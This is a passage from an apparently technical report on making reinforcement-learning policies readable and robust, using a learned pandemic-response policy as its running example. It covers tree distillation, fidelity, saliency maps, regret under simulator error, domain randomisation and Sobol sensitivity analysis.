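The trees lost almost no reward on the two simplest tasks, but lost 44% on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is the likely cause. On LunarLander, the tree did much better than its teacher network, possibly because the network had overfitted and the simpler rule generalised better.

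### Measuring how hard a policy is to read

Few people would call a tree with 1,024 leaves readable. Kohler and colleagues tried to measure readability without human readers, using two definitions from the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton. The first is how hard it is for a person to work out the policy's action in a given situation, and the second is how hard it is to read the whole policy. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a stand-in for the first, and the policy's size in bytes for the second.

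Such a comparison is fair only if every policy is written in the same form. A network can look fast because the software multiplies tables of numbers at once, which no human reader can do. Kohler and colleagues therefore translated each policy into a plain Python program with every calculation written out. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores even when one had many times more parameters than another.

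They distilled about 40,000 policies: 35,000 for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The students were linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (whose conditions can combine several inputs) and small neural networks. Trees ran faster than networks because a tree follows only one path for each decision. Their files could also be larger than those of networks with a similar number of parameters, because they have to contain every path. A reader may therefore prefer a tree for checking one decision but a very small network for reading the entire policy.

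The log-linear pandemic policy is harder to follow than Custode and Iacca's tree by the time measure. Computing a state's decision takes ten weighted sums of about eleven inputs each, or more than a hundred multiplications, while the tree needs at most two comparisons. But a reader of the log-linear policy can calculate how the odds respond to a small change in any input, an advantage that neither measure captures.

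No policy class gave the best combination of reward and readability on every task. A small network was best for LunarLander, and a tree was best for the game Pong, which the least readable policies failed to solve. The number of inputs mattered most for how readable a good policy could be. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180. The pandemic policy's state-level actors have few inputs by this standard, but the federal actor observes 51 jurisdictions at once.

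Readable policies are also easier for a computer to check. A program called a solver can search for states in which, for example, the lander is close to the ground and the policy still pushes it down. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the policy is safe in that respect for every state in the range, including those that never came up in testing. Kohler and colleagues ran 500 random queries per task on small networks and found that the time needed for such proofs fell steeply as the networks became smaller and faster. They note that nobody yet knows how to write a set of queries that covers every risk.

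The main weakness of the two measures is that no human reader tested them. Kohler and colleagues support them by noting that they agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the time measure favours trees and the size measure sometimes favours networks, so one of them would have agreed with the opposite finding. Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean. "Infected share above 1%" and "feature 12 above 14,173" take about the same time to compute, but only the first is meaningful to an official.

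### Pruning, and what it removes

Ringer and Tokic tried to get readable trees by pruning large ones. Their most successful method counts how often the policy passes through each branching point, removes the least-used ones in batches, and runs the smaller tree. If the average reward falls too far, it restores the batch and tries again with half of it. It records each accepted cut, so a reviewer can see how the cut affected the reward.

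On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the network scored 262 and the full tree, with 1,024 leaves, scored 236.5. As the tree was made smaller, the reward fell to 137.9 at 116 leaves, then recovered to 206.4 at 32 leaves, just above the usual pass mark of 200. Some of this recovery could be luck, because rewards varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 165. Still, the 32-leaf tree kept most of the full tree's performance with 1/32 of the leaves.

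Removing the least-used branches first is risky for a public policy. A branch that handles a contagious new variant might be used in one simulated pandemic out of a thousand, so deleting it would barely change the average reward. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used branches are essential, so they check the reward after each cut. But that check can only protect branches that affect the reward in the episodes they run. An agency that wanted a shorter rule could exclude the branches for emergencies from pruning.

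### When the readable policy and the network disagree

A serious objection to distillation is that the tree explains its own decisions and not the network's. How much this matters depends on fidelity, which researchers usually measure as the share of states in which both policies choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{student}}(s) = \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\}$$

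Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, show that an average of this kind can reveal little. Their method looks for the boundaries at which a network switches from one action to another. For each state, it calculates how much every input contributed to the decision. It groups these lists into as many clusters as there are actions, finds a state about halfway between each pair of clusters, and records which action the network outputs there. Finally, it fits a tree or a regression to the results.

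This produced 36 boundary states in the game MsPacman, which has 9 actions, and 153 in RoadRunner, which has 18. These are very few examples for reconstructing a network that plays from a screen image. A logistic regression for MsPacman matched its network in 82.9% of states but played badly. A tree for RoadRunner matched its network in only 54.7% of states but outscored it. Evidently many disagreements did no harm, while a few in certain states could ruin a game.

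The trees were also hard to interpret, which fidelity can't measure. A separate network had compressed each screen into 16 numbers with no known meaning, and the trees' conditions referred to those numbers. One branch tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A reader can follow such a tree to an action but can't judge whether the conditions leading to it are good reasons for taking it. Qian and Zhao list this loss of meaning among their limitations.

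Qian and colleagues' later method, *ReShap*, drops the boundary states and fits the student to every state that the network visits in 1,000 episodes. This provides much more data, but it is behaviour cloning, so the student still gets no examples from states that only its own mistakes would reach. *ReShap* also includes an odd case in which an MsPacman network took the same action throughout the recorded games. A student that always chose this action would have 100% fidelity on those games but would explain nothing about when the network might act differently.

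High fidelity can also hide disagreement in rare but important situations. The pandemic simulation's 51 state-level actors make about 15 decisions each, or roughly 765 in all. A tree with 98% fidelity would disagree with the network on about 15 of them. The fidelity score would be the same whether those disagreements were scattered harmlessly over quiet months or all came at the first peak, one in each of the 15 worst-hit states.

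Reporting fidelity separately for different situations can show where a distilled tree is less accurate. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) does this for trees distilled from two simulated rescue workers. For the engineer, the tree was right 96% of the time in rescue behaviour but only 83% in search behaviour. A pandemic version could give separate figures for rising infections, falling infections and the weeks before vaccines arrive. It could also weight each state by how serious a mistake there would be, as Q-DAgger does in training.

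The best reply to the objection is to deploy the tree instead of the network. The tree is then the actual policy, so its fidelity to the network no longer matters. When the LunarLander tree replaced the network, it earned 84 points more. The two must therefore act differently in at least some states, and in those states the tree would be misleading as an explanation of the network.

Replacing the network with a decision tree can lose almost no reward, as in CartPole, or about half of it, as in Walker2d. The developers also have to repeat their robustness tests on the tree, because results for the network don't carry over. If the loss is too large and the network stays in service, the tree can still suggest what to investigate. An agency should not present the tree's logic as the reason for a particular decision without checking that the network made the same choice in that situation and in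 similar ones.

### What saliency maps show

Saliency maps mark the parts of a network's input that affected a decision, while leaving the network unchanged. A common method blurs a small patch of a game screen, measures how much the network's action scores change, and repeats this across the screen. The patches that change the scores most when blurred appear brightest. People tend to infer the network's strategy from the bright areas.

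Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps. Forty proposed to explain the program's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test. One claim held that a program had noticed a diver in a game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would disprove this.

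Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim that a network trained to play Breakout had learned to aim at tunnels. In this game, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can destroy bricks from behind. The claim was based on a saliency map that was bright around the tunnel. If the claim is right, the bright area should move with the tunnel.

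Blurring the screen could not settle whether the network was aiming at tunnels, because it produces images that never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues used a version of Breakout that let them change the game itself. They shifted the bricks sideways, and in other trials mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The bright area on the saliency map did not follow the tunnel, so neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained the original pattern. The experiment shows that a convincing explanation from a saliency map can fail its first direct test, but it covered only one way of training a network and does not rule out that other networks aim at tunnels.

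Later methods such as *ReShap* avoid impossible inputs, but their contribution scores still describe one state at a time. Qian and Zhao note that such scores do not give an overall understanding of the policy. Explanations of what would have to change for the policy to act differently could fill some of the gap, but Saulières notes in a survey of papers up to 2024 that such explanations remain under-represented in the field.

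The Breakout test has a simple equivalent for a pandemic policy. Suppose a neural network relaxes restrictions in January, and an attribution method highlights the number of vaccinated people. To check this explanation, an analyst could delay the vaccines in the simulator by six months. If the network still relaxes restrictions in January, at similar infection levels, the vaccinations were not the reason.

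### Can people predict what the policy will do?

Recent user studies have begun to test how readable policies are by asking people to predict actions. Qian and Zhao showed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning four MsPacman situations each, along with a distilled tree, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded accuracy, response time and a trust rating from 1 to 5. *ReShap* uses the same kind of prediction task, and also asks people to compare clips of the original and distilled policies and rate their trust in each. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, participants read a written explanation of a rescue worker's behaviour and predicted its next move.

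Prediction is a good test because, unlike a trust rating, it has a right answer. But Qian and Zhao marked answers against the tree's output, so a participant who followed the tree perfectly would still mispredict the network wherever the two disagree. They also tested only one tree in one game, and their study can't show whether trees are easier to predict than linear rules or whether people without technical training could do as well.

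Predicting an action is also easier than judging it. Someone can follow Custode and Iacca's tree to stage 3 without noticing that, under the published definition of its inputs, the policy might never reopen. None of these three studies asked participants to find a fault in a policy, as a public official reviewing one would need to do. A more useful study would plant known faults in some policies, such as a drift towards lower stringency over time, and ask officials which policies they would refuse to use.

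## Does the policy still do better when the simulator is wrong?

The basic way to test a trained policy against errors in the simulator is to freeze the policy, change one or more of the simulator's parameters, and run the policy again. The analyst also runs a comparison policy in the changed simulator, records both scores, and repeats this for other parameter values. For the pandemic policy, the analyst can use this test to estimate how well it would work if restrictions slowed the virus less than the simulator assumes, which an official could not learn from reading the policy's weights.

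Freezing the policy matters because a government has to choose its policy before it knows which world is the real one. Retraining the policy in every changed world removes that constraint, so good results would show only that the learning method can cope with those worlds.

A frozen policy can still change its actions. If infections rise faster in the changed world, the policy receives a higher infection input and tends to choose a stricter level, even though its weights are the same. The test therefore covers the policy's ability to correct for unexpected changes that show up in its inputs.

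### Gain over baseline and regret

Let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. The gain over baseline is then

$$\text{Gain}(\xi) = J(\pi,\xi) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\xi)$$

Regret is its distance from the best policy for that world:

$$\text{Regret}(\xi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\xi) - J(\pi,\xi)$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over the policies that the developers would accept, such as all log-linear ones.

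A policy can keep a positive gain and still have a large regret. As an invented example, suppose restrictions eliminate far fewer jobs than in the simulator. The past measures score 0.90, and the learned policy scores only 0.93 because it still relaxes restrictions as early as it did in the simulator. A policy trained for this world would stay strict for longer and score 1.10. The learned policy therefore has a gain of 0.03 and a regret of 0.17. It achieves only 15% of the possible 0.20 improvement over the past measures, yet this world would look like a success on a chart of gains.

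Conversely, if the past measures happen to suit a changed world almost perfectly, the learned policy might do 0.01 worse than them and still be within 0.02 of the best.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, note that plotting a robot policy's score against a changing parameter does not show how far the score falls below that of the best policy for each value. To estimate this gap, they sample new simulators, train reference policies in them, and compare each reference with the tested policy under the same starting conditions and noise. The estimate may be too low because training can fail to find the best policy.

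Regret is a harsh standard, because nobody can match the best policy for each world without knowing which world they are in. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who wants to be thrown as low as possible and must set the spring without knowing the planet. A fairer target is the single setting that does best on average. Their measure, the optimality gap, uses that target:

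$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\pi',\xi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

The optimality gap is how much a public policy could have gained from better training with the same knowledge. Average regret also includes the value of knowing the true parameters. A government could use that value to decide how much to spend on finding them out.

The same work explains why a policy's score in its own training simulator tends to be too high. Suppose two policies would each truly score 1.00, but errors in the simulator move each score up or down by 0.05, independently and with equal probability. Training keeps whichever scores higher. The chosen policy's simulated score is 1.05 three times out of four and 0.95 otherwise, which averages 1.025, although its true score is 1.00. Muratore and colleagues call this excess the simulation optimisation bias. The scores of past government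 measures do not have this bias, because nobody chose those measures by their scores in the simulator. Some of the pandemic policy's 4.7% gain could therefore come from this bias.

The bias can make policies fail on real machines. Muratore and colleagues trained policies in simulation to balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart, using a single set of parameter values. The policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real equipment they failed in all but two trials with the ball and every trial with the pole.

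### The pandemic test

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, tested their policy by rescaling two responses to stringency. A multiplier $m^\beta$ changes how strongly restrictions affect transmission, and $m^w$ changes how strongly they affect unemployment:

$$\beta_t = m^\beta \beta^\sigma \sigma_{t-29} + \beta^0, \qquad U_t = \mathrm{softplus}\Big(m^w \sum_k w_k \tilde U^k_t\Big) + U^0$$

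Both multipliers were 1 during training. The team then tested a grid of combinations, with $m^\beta$ from 0.85 to 1.15 and $m^w$ from 0.5 to 1.5. For each combination, it recorded the federal actor's social welfare under the learned policies and under the real measures of 2020 and 2021.

As expected, social welfare fell under both sets of policies when restrictions caused more job losses or did less to slow the virus, but it fell less under the learned ones. The learned policies kept a gain over most of the grid and lost it only where both responses were strongly changed.

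A range of 15% either way is wide enough to matter, because small changes in transmission compound. Suppose a state has $\beta^0 = 0.25$ and $\beta^\sigma = -0.02$ (again invented numbers). At level 9 the transmission rate is 0.07, just under 1/14, the rate below which an outbreak shrinks when almost everyone is susceptible. With $m^\beta = 0.85$, the rate at level 9 is 0.097, so the level no longer contains the virus and infections double about every four weeks.

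However, the multiplier has little effect at low stringency. At level 1, it changes the rate only from 0.23 to 0.233. The constant $\beta^0$, which sets how fast the virus spreads without restrictions, is the same throughout the grid. The test therefore does not cover a more contagious variant, which would raise $\beta^0$.

Trott and colleagues defend such perturbations as a proxy for fitting errors, noisy data and other causes of miscalibration, and possibly for a misspecified model. For example, unemployment may be under-reported. If restrictions eliminate 50% more jobs than the official figures show, then $m^w = 1.5$ roughly reproduces the true response, and the test checks whether a policy trained on the faulty figures would still have beaten the real measures. The argument is sensible for errors that change the size of a response. It also makes the test easier to run, since nobody has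 to know where the error came from.

Other errors in the data leave the size of the response almost unchanged. If officials had recorded only half of all COVID-19 deaths, the team would also have inferred half the true number of infected and recovered people, because it worked backwards from deaths to infections. The infected group would still have grown by the same percentage each day, so the estimated transmission rate would be nearly correct early in the pandemic. But the simulator would start with too few infected people and too many susceptible ones, an error that no value of $m^\beta$ reproduces.

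### A baseline that could not react

The learned policies could adjust to the changed conditions at each point of the grid, but the simulator replayed the historical stringency levels and subsidies unchanged.

If restrictions had worked less well, deaths in the spring of 2020 would have been higher, and many governors would probably have tightened further or waited longer to reopen. In the replay, they follow the same calendar regardless. This gives the learned policy an advantage that grows with distance from the centre of the grid, and it could account for much of the finding that the policy's welfare was more robust. Almost any rule that responds to infections, even a crude one, might look robust next to a fixed schedule.

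A better comparison would let the baseline react to conditions too. An analyst could use the historical record to fit a simple rule that sets stringency based on recent deaths and unemployment, then run that rule in each changed version of the simulator. The rule would imitate governors imperfectly, but if the learned policy still did better, its ability to react would be a much weaker explanation for the gain.

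Subsidies complicate the comparison further, because part of the federal gain came from paying far less in subsidies. The replay includes the historical payments at every grid point, and neither multiplier changes the cost of borrowing to fund them. If borrowing costs more than a dollar per dollar paid, and the learned federal policy keeps paying little, this part of its lead will remain under almost any change to the two responses. The gain would then look robust for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. Giving the replay and the learned policy the same subsidies would remove this part of the lead.

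The published grid also covers only the federal actor. At the grid's central setting, 18 of the 51 state-level actors already did no better than under the real measures, so governors would want a separate grid for each state.

The team also did not measure regret, which would require retraining the policies in the changed worlds and comparing them with the frozen ones. Trott and colleagues say that training takes one or two days, so retraining at the four corners of the grid, one after another, would take about four to eight days. The result would show whether the learned policies were still close to the best available in those worlds or had only outperformed a schedule that could not react.

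### Were the ranges wide enough?

The range of parameter values tested should reflect how wrong the parameters might be. Trott and colleagues did not base theirs on the uncertainty of the fit, but they published how much of the variation in the real data the simulator reproduced when given the measures actually taken.

| | Unemployment | COVID-19 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance captured, 2020 | 80% | 39% |
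| Variance captured, January to April 2021 | 54% | 35% |
| Range tested for the response to stringency | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.85 to 1.15 |

The team fitted the simulator only to 2020 data, so the 2021 figures test its forecasts. On the usual definition, a model that captures 35% of the variance has a typical error about 81% as large as that from always predicting the average. For unemployment in 2021, the corresponding figure is 68%. The simulator followed national trends much more closely, but the learned policy chooses restrictions state by state.

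The team should have varied the transmission response more than the unemployment response, because the simulator was worse at predicting deaths than unemployment. Instead, the team varied the transmission response by 15% and the unemployment response by 50%. It may have chosen the narrower range because transmission compounds, but compounding makes errors in the slope more damaging without making them less likely.

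The fit statistics alone can't give the correct ranges, because the unexplained 61% of the variance in deaths in 2020 includes random variation between states and days, errors in the fixed values of 2% and 14 days, and anything other than restrictions that affects transmission. An analyst could get closer by using the slope's standard error from the original regression. If a state's slope were −0.02 with a standard error of 0.003, its 95% interval would run from about −0.026 to −0.014, and $m^\beta$ should run from about 0.7 to 1.3. This interval would cover only sampling error, and would be valid only if the regression has the right form.

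Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, use data to set the range of parameter values they plan for. Their program keeps a large collection of possible parameter sets for an epidemic model of England. When a new count of intensive care patients arrives, it gives more weight to the sets that predicted the count well. Every ten days it draws sets from this collection and plans against all of them to choose one of four levels of restrictions. The draws vary widely in parameters that the data leave uncertain, and this variation shrinks as evidence accumulates.

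Iannucci and colleagues' controllers substantially reduced the burden on intensive care over 300 simulated days, compared with England's real measures. But the outcomes were generated by fitting the same epidemic model to the whole record, so the controllers were never tested in a case where the form of the model was wrong. The real measures were again a fixed record. The controllers also kept learning during the run, so the study tested a method for updating decisions, not a frozen policy.

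The pandemic team also left most of the simulator unchanged in its grid. It did not vary the 29-day delay, the 2% death rate, the 14-day recovery period, the date of the first vaccines or the cost of borrowing, although methods exist for varying many parameters together. Leaving out the vaccine date is a serious omission, because testing only one date cannot reveal the policy's drift towards lower stringency over time.

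The two multipliers also applied to all 51 jurisdictions at once. In reality, the simulator would more likely overstate the effect of restrictions in some states and understate it in others. Those errors would partly cancel at the national level, so the uniform change is a harder test for the federal actor. We learn less from it about individual states, whose errors could be larger than any on the grid.

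Even so, the team reported more than many others do. According to *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025), equation-based simulators like this one are often validated poorly or not at all against real outcomes. Because Trott and colleagues published the fit alongside the grid, readers can see that the grid supports a limited conclusion. The learned policies would still have beaten a fixed replay of the real measures on federal social welfare if the simulator was moderately wrong about the size of either response and correct about everything else.

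### A two-stage test that retrained its agent

In a later COVID-19 study, *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) set out to test a policy beyond the data that produced it. They first trained a neural network on records from 186 countries. Every seven days, the network chose one of three levels of lockdown and one of three levels of travel restriction. Its reward combined falls in infections and deaths with a rise in recoveries.

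On held-out data, the network reached a cumulative reward of about 12.5% after 100 weeks, compared with 9.5% for the governments' decisions. It chose a moderate lockdown with moderate travel restrictions 57% of the time and moderate travel restrictions alone another 41%. It never chose a strict lockdown. The governments most often did nothing, also 57% of the time. The records contain only the results of what governments actually did, so a model had to estimate the results of the network's different choices. Abdollahi and colleagues stress that the result holds within their simplified model, and that the network learned from complete records that no government had at the time.

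In the second stage, they trained the agent again, with the same learning procedure, in a simulator that divides people into susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered and dead. Infections and deaths were lower in the last 20% of this training than in the first 20%. The paper describes this as a test of the agent in unseen scenarios, although the reported comparison is between two parts of the agent's training in the new simulator.

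That improvement shows that the agent could learn in the new simulator, but not that the network from the first stage would work there. The improvement is also easy to achieve, because the agent starts with entirely random actions and reduces their share to 10% over 500 of its 1,000 episodes. If the reduction is steady, the agent was acting at random at least 64% of the time throughout the first 20% of training.

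Abdollahi and colleagues could have run a frozen test with little extra work. They had already dropped six inputs, such as average age and national income, so that the data and the simulator would use the same variables. They could therefore have fixed the weights of the network trained in the first stage and run it in the simulator under different transmission and death rates. They do warn that training on simulated data risks circularity, since an agent may learn quirks of the simulator instead of how a disease behaves.

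### Training for a wrong simulator

Testing finds weaknesses after training, but developers can also try to prevent them by varying the simulator's parameters during training, a technique called domain randomisation. The program draws new parameter values before each episode or group of episodes, and the policy has to do well on average across them.

*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for training robots in the Gazebo simulator, compares two policies for a quadrotor drone that balances an upside-down pendulum. One policy was trained with fixed parameters, and the other was trained while the drone's mass, inertia and motor reaction times varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the fixed-parameter policy averaged a reward of 440 and the other averaged 643, or 46% more. The policy trained with varied parameters had scored about 7% lower during training, so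 choosing by training score would have selected the policy that did worse in the tests.

The range can be too narrow or too wide. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), walking robots trained with an intermediate range missed their target forward speed by 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.27 for a wide range and 0.35 for a narrow one. A policy trained on too wide a range tends to become cautious in all conditions. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that the real system is not guaranteed to lie inside the chosen range.

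*Sim2Act*, a recent method for supply chains, aims to make a policy robust without this excess caution. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Act*, start from the observation that a simulator can be accurate on average and still rank two actions in the wrong order. If the true rewards of two shipping options are 0.52 and 0.50, an error of 0.03 on one of them is enough to reverse the choice. Their method works in two steps:

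1. While the simulator learns from past orders, a second program gives more weight to the situations and actions where its predictions are worst, and the simulator then concentrates on correcting those.
2. While the policy learns, the method adds noise to each situation to create a group of similar ones. It rewards actions that do better than the group's average, instead of preparing for the worst member of the group.

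*Sim2Act* scores policies on a dataset of about 165,000 orders by adding profit and on-time delivery, each between 0 and 1. Under strong noise, the *Sim2Act* policy's score fell from 1.1232 to 1.1222, while the score of its predecessor, Sim2Dec, fell about 6%, from 1.1034 to 1.0342. In the worst 5% of runs under noise, *Sim2Act* averaged 0.61 and Sim2Dec 0.53.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of error. The test noise resembles the training noise, and a simulator learned from past orders still calculated the rewards. Cao and colleagues did not run the policy in a real supply chain, or in a simulator where, for example, late deliveries had a different cause.

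People's behaviour is a further assumption that can be wrong. In the pandemic test, the federal policy always faced the 51 state policies that had trained alongside it, and real governors might respond to subsidies quite differently. Some of the same researchers had already worked on this problem for the AI Economist's tax simulations. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, train a government policy against the worst plausible response $x$ to it:

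$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{x \in X(\pi)}\ J(\pi, x)$$

The set $X(\pi)$ contains responses from nearly rational people, including some who make small mistakes or want slightly different things than the designers assumed. The resulting tax policies raised social welfare by up to 15%, even with kinds of simulated taxpayers that had not appeared in training. However, preparing for the worst case can make a policy too conservative, a problem that *Sim2Act* tries to avoid.

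The pandemic team listed domain randomisation among the techniques that could make its policies more robust, but trained with both multipliers fixed at 1. An obvious next step would be to vary the multipliers between episodes. The policy observes only current conditions and one past stringency level, so it would have little information about which values applied and would probably learn a compromise. The original grid would no longer be an independent test, because it covers the same range as the training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends evaluating policies trained this way on parameter settings held out of training, which for the pandemic policy could include a late vaccine or a more contagious virus.

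## Which assumptions matter most, and how is that measured?

If the pandemic team added a late vaccine and a more contagious virus to its two-parameter grid, it would have four assumptions to vary, or 625 combinations with five values each. Varying the simulator's other fixed values too could easily bring the number of assumptions to ten, and the grid would then have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations.

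Global sensitivity analysis uses a sample of combinations, instead of the full grid, to estimate how much each assumption, or factor, contributes to the variation in an output. The estimates depend on which output is chosen. For example, a higher death rate might lower social welfare by the same amount under the learned policy and under the real measures. The death rate would then have a large effect on welfare but none on the gain over baseline. If the question is whether to prefer the learned policy, the output should be the gain.

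### What one-at-a-time tests miss

The most common shortcut is to set every factor to its best estimate, then change one factor at a time, recording how the output changes and resetting each factor before changing the next. With two changes per factor, ten factors need only 21 runs, including the baseline.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the output be

$$Y = x_1 + 3x_1x_2$$

with both factors uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At the centre, $x_1 = 0$, so $Y$ stays at zero whatever $x_2$ is, and a one-at-a-time test finds that $x_2$ is irrelevant. But at $x_1 = 1$, moving $x_2$ from −1 to 1 raises $Y$ from −2 to 4.

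In a pandemic simulator, a six-month delay in vaccines may do little harm if restrictions can contain the virus, but a lot of harm if they can't. If the best estimate is that they can, an analyst who changes only the vaccine delay would miss the greater harm.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made the general objection with geometry. Rescale every factor so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations then fill a cube, and no one-at-a-time point is more than half a unit from the centre, so all of them lie inside a ball of radius 1/2. With two factors, the ball (a circle) fills 79% of the square. With ten, it fills

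$$\frac{\pi^5}{5!}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0025$$

or about 0.25% of the cube. Saltelli restated the argument for a wider audience in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a research bulletin from the Autonomous University of Barcelona. He put the share of published analyses with this kind of flaw at "apparently 96 over 100 in 2014".

The volume figure is a little rhetorical, since any finite set of points has zero volume, even a well-chosen one. More importantly, one-at-a-time sampling never moves two factors away from the centre together, so it can't detect interactions between them. This does no harm if the factors' effects add up, but nobody knows whether they do in a complicated simulator before testing it. The pandemic grid varied its two multipliers together, so it could detect an interaction between them, but not between either multiplier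 and the vaccine date.

### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap improvement in 1991. It still moves one factor at a time, but from many different starting points.

1. Divide each factor's range into a few equally spaced values, pick a combination at random and run the simulator.
2. Move one factor by a fixed step and run the simulator again. The change in the output divided by the step is that factor's elementary effect at that point.
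3. Leave the factor at its new value and move another, in random order, until each has moved once. For $p$ factors, this takes $p+1$ runs.
4. Repeat from $r$ random starting points, which takes $r(p+1)$ runs in all.
5. For each factor, compute the average size of its effects, ignoring their signs, and their standard deviation.

In the example, the elementary effect of $x_2$ is $3x_1$. It is positive in half of the square and negative in the other half, so its average is zero. The average of its absolute value is 1.5, close to the 1.67 for $x_1$, so screening by absolute values detects $x_2$. The standard deviation is 1.73 for both factors. These large values mean that each factor's effect depends on the starting point, either because the factor interacts with others or because the response to it is curved, and Morris screening cannot distinguish between these causes.

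### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the output among the factors and their interactions. Each factor has two indices:

$$S_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_k]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x_{\sim k})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $x_{\sim k}$ stands for all factors except $k$. The first-order index $S_k$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the true value of factor $k$. The total index $T_k$ is the share that would remain if we knew every factor except $k$. When the factors are independent, $T_k$ equals $S_k$ plus the shares from all interactions that involve factor $k$.

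The example is simple enough to work out by hand. A uniform variable between −1 and 1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3.

- For a fixed $x_1$, the average of $Y$ over $x_2$ is just $x_1$, which has a variance of 1/3.
- For a fixed $x_2$, the average of $Y$ over $x_1$ is 0 whatever $x_2$ is, so the variance is 0.
- The interaction $3x_1x_2$ has a variance of $9 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = 1$.

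The total variance is therefore 4/3.

| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.75 |

The total indices add up to 1.75 because the interaction counts towards both. The first-order index of $x_2$ is zero, so an analyst who computed only first-order indices would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is unimportant, just as with the one-at-a-time test. The first-order index $S_k$ is the one to use when choosing which factor to measure first. Here, measuring $x_1$ removes a quarter of the variance, and measuring $x_2$ alone removes none. The total index $T_k$ is the one to use when deciding which factors to leave at their best estimates, because only a total index near zero shows that a factor is unimportant both alone and in combination with the others.

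Real simulators don't allow this kind of algebra, so analysts estimate the indices from runs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, describe a standard scheme:

1. Draw $N$ random combinations of the factors and store them as the rows of a table $A$. Draw another $N$ for a table $B$.
2. For each factor $k$, copy $A$ and replace column $k$ with the same column from $B$. Call the result $C_k$.
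3. Run the simulator on every row of all $p+2$ tables, which takes $(p+2)N$ runs.
4. Estimate the indices from the outputs $f$ and their variance $\hat V$:

$$\hat T_k = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(A_i)-f(C_{k,i})\big)^2, \qquad \hat S_k = \frac{1}{N\hat V}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(B_i)\big(f(C_{k,i})-f(A_i)\big)$$

Matching rows of $A$ and $C_k$ differ only in factor $k$, so any difference in output comes from that factor. If a row of $A$ is (0.5, 0.2) and the same row of $B$ is (−0.4, 0.8), the row of $C_2$ is (0.5, 0.8). The outputs for $A$ and $C_2$ are 0.8 and 1.7, and half the squared difference is 0.405. Over many rows, half the squared difference averages 1, and dividing by the output variance of 4/3 gives a total index of 0.75 for factor 2. The first-order formula compares $B$ with $C_k$ because their matching rows share only factor $k$.

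| Method, for ten factors | Runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, two moves each | 21 | Effects near the best estimate |
| Morris, 20 starting points | 220 | A rough ranking, with signs of interaction or curvature |
| Sobol, $N = 1{,}000$ | 12,000 | Each factor's share of the variance |
| Full grid, five values each | 9,765,625 | The output at every grid point |

The methods also work well in sequence. If Morris screening shows that six of the ten factors barely matter, a Sobol analysis of the other four takes 6,000 runs.

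Including a policy in the simulator complicates the analysis in two ways. First, the pandemic policy picks its actions at random according to the probabilities it assigns them, so two runs with identical factors can give different results. This noise enters the squared differences in step 4 and makes every factor look more important than it is. To reduce it, the analyst can average several episodes for each row or reuse the same random numbers in matching rows.

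The other complication is computing time, which depends on whether the output is gain or regret. Gain is measured on a frozen policy, which needs no further training, so 12,000 runs may be feasible. Regret requires the best policy for each combination. The low end of the pandemic team's estimate is one day of training per combination. At that rate, 12,000 combinations would take almost 33 years one after another, and even Morris screening would take more than seven months.

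### The ranges are assumptions too

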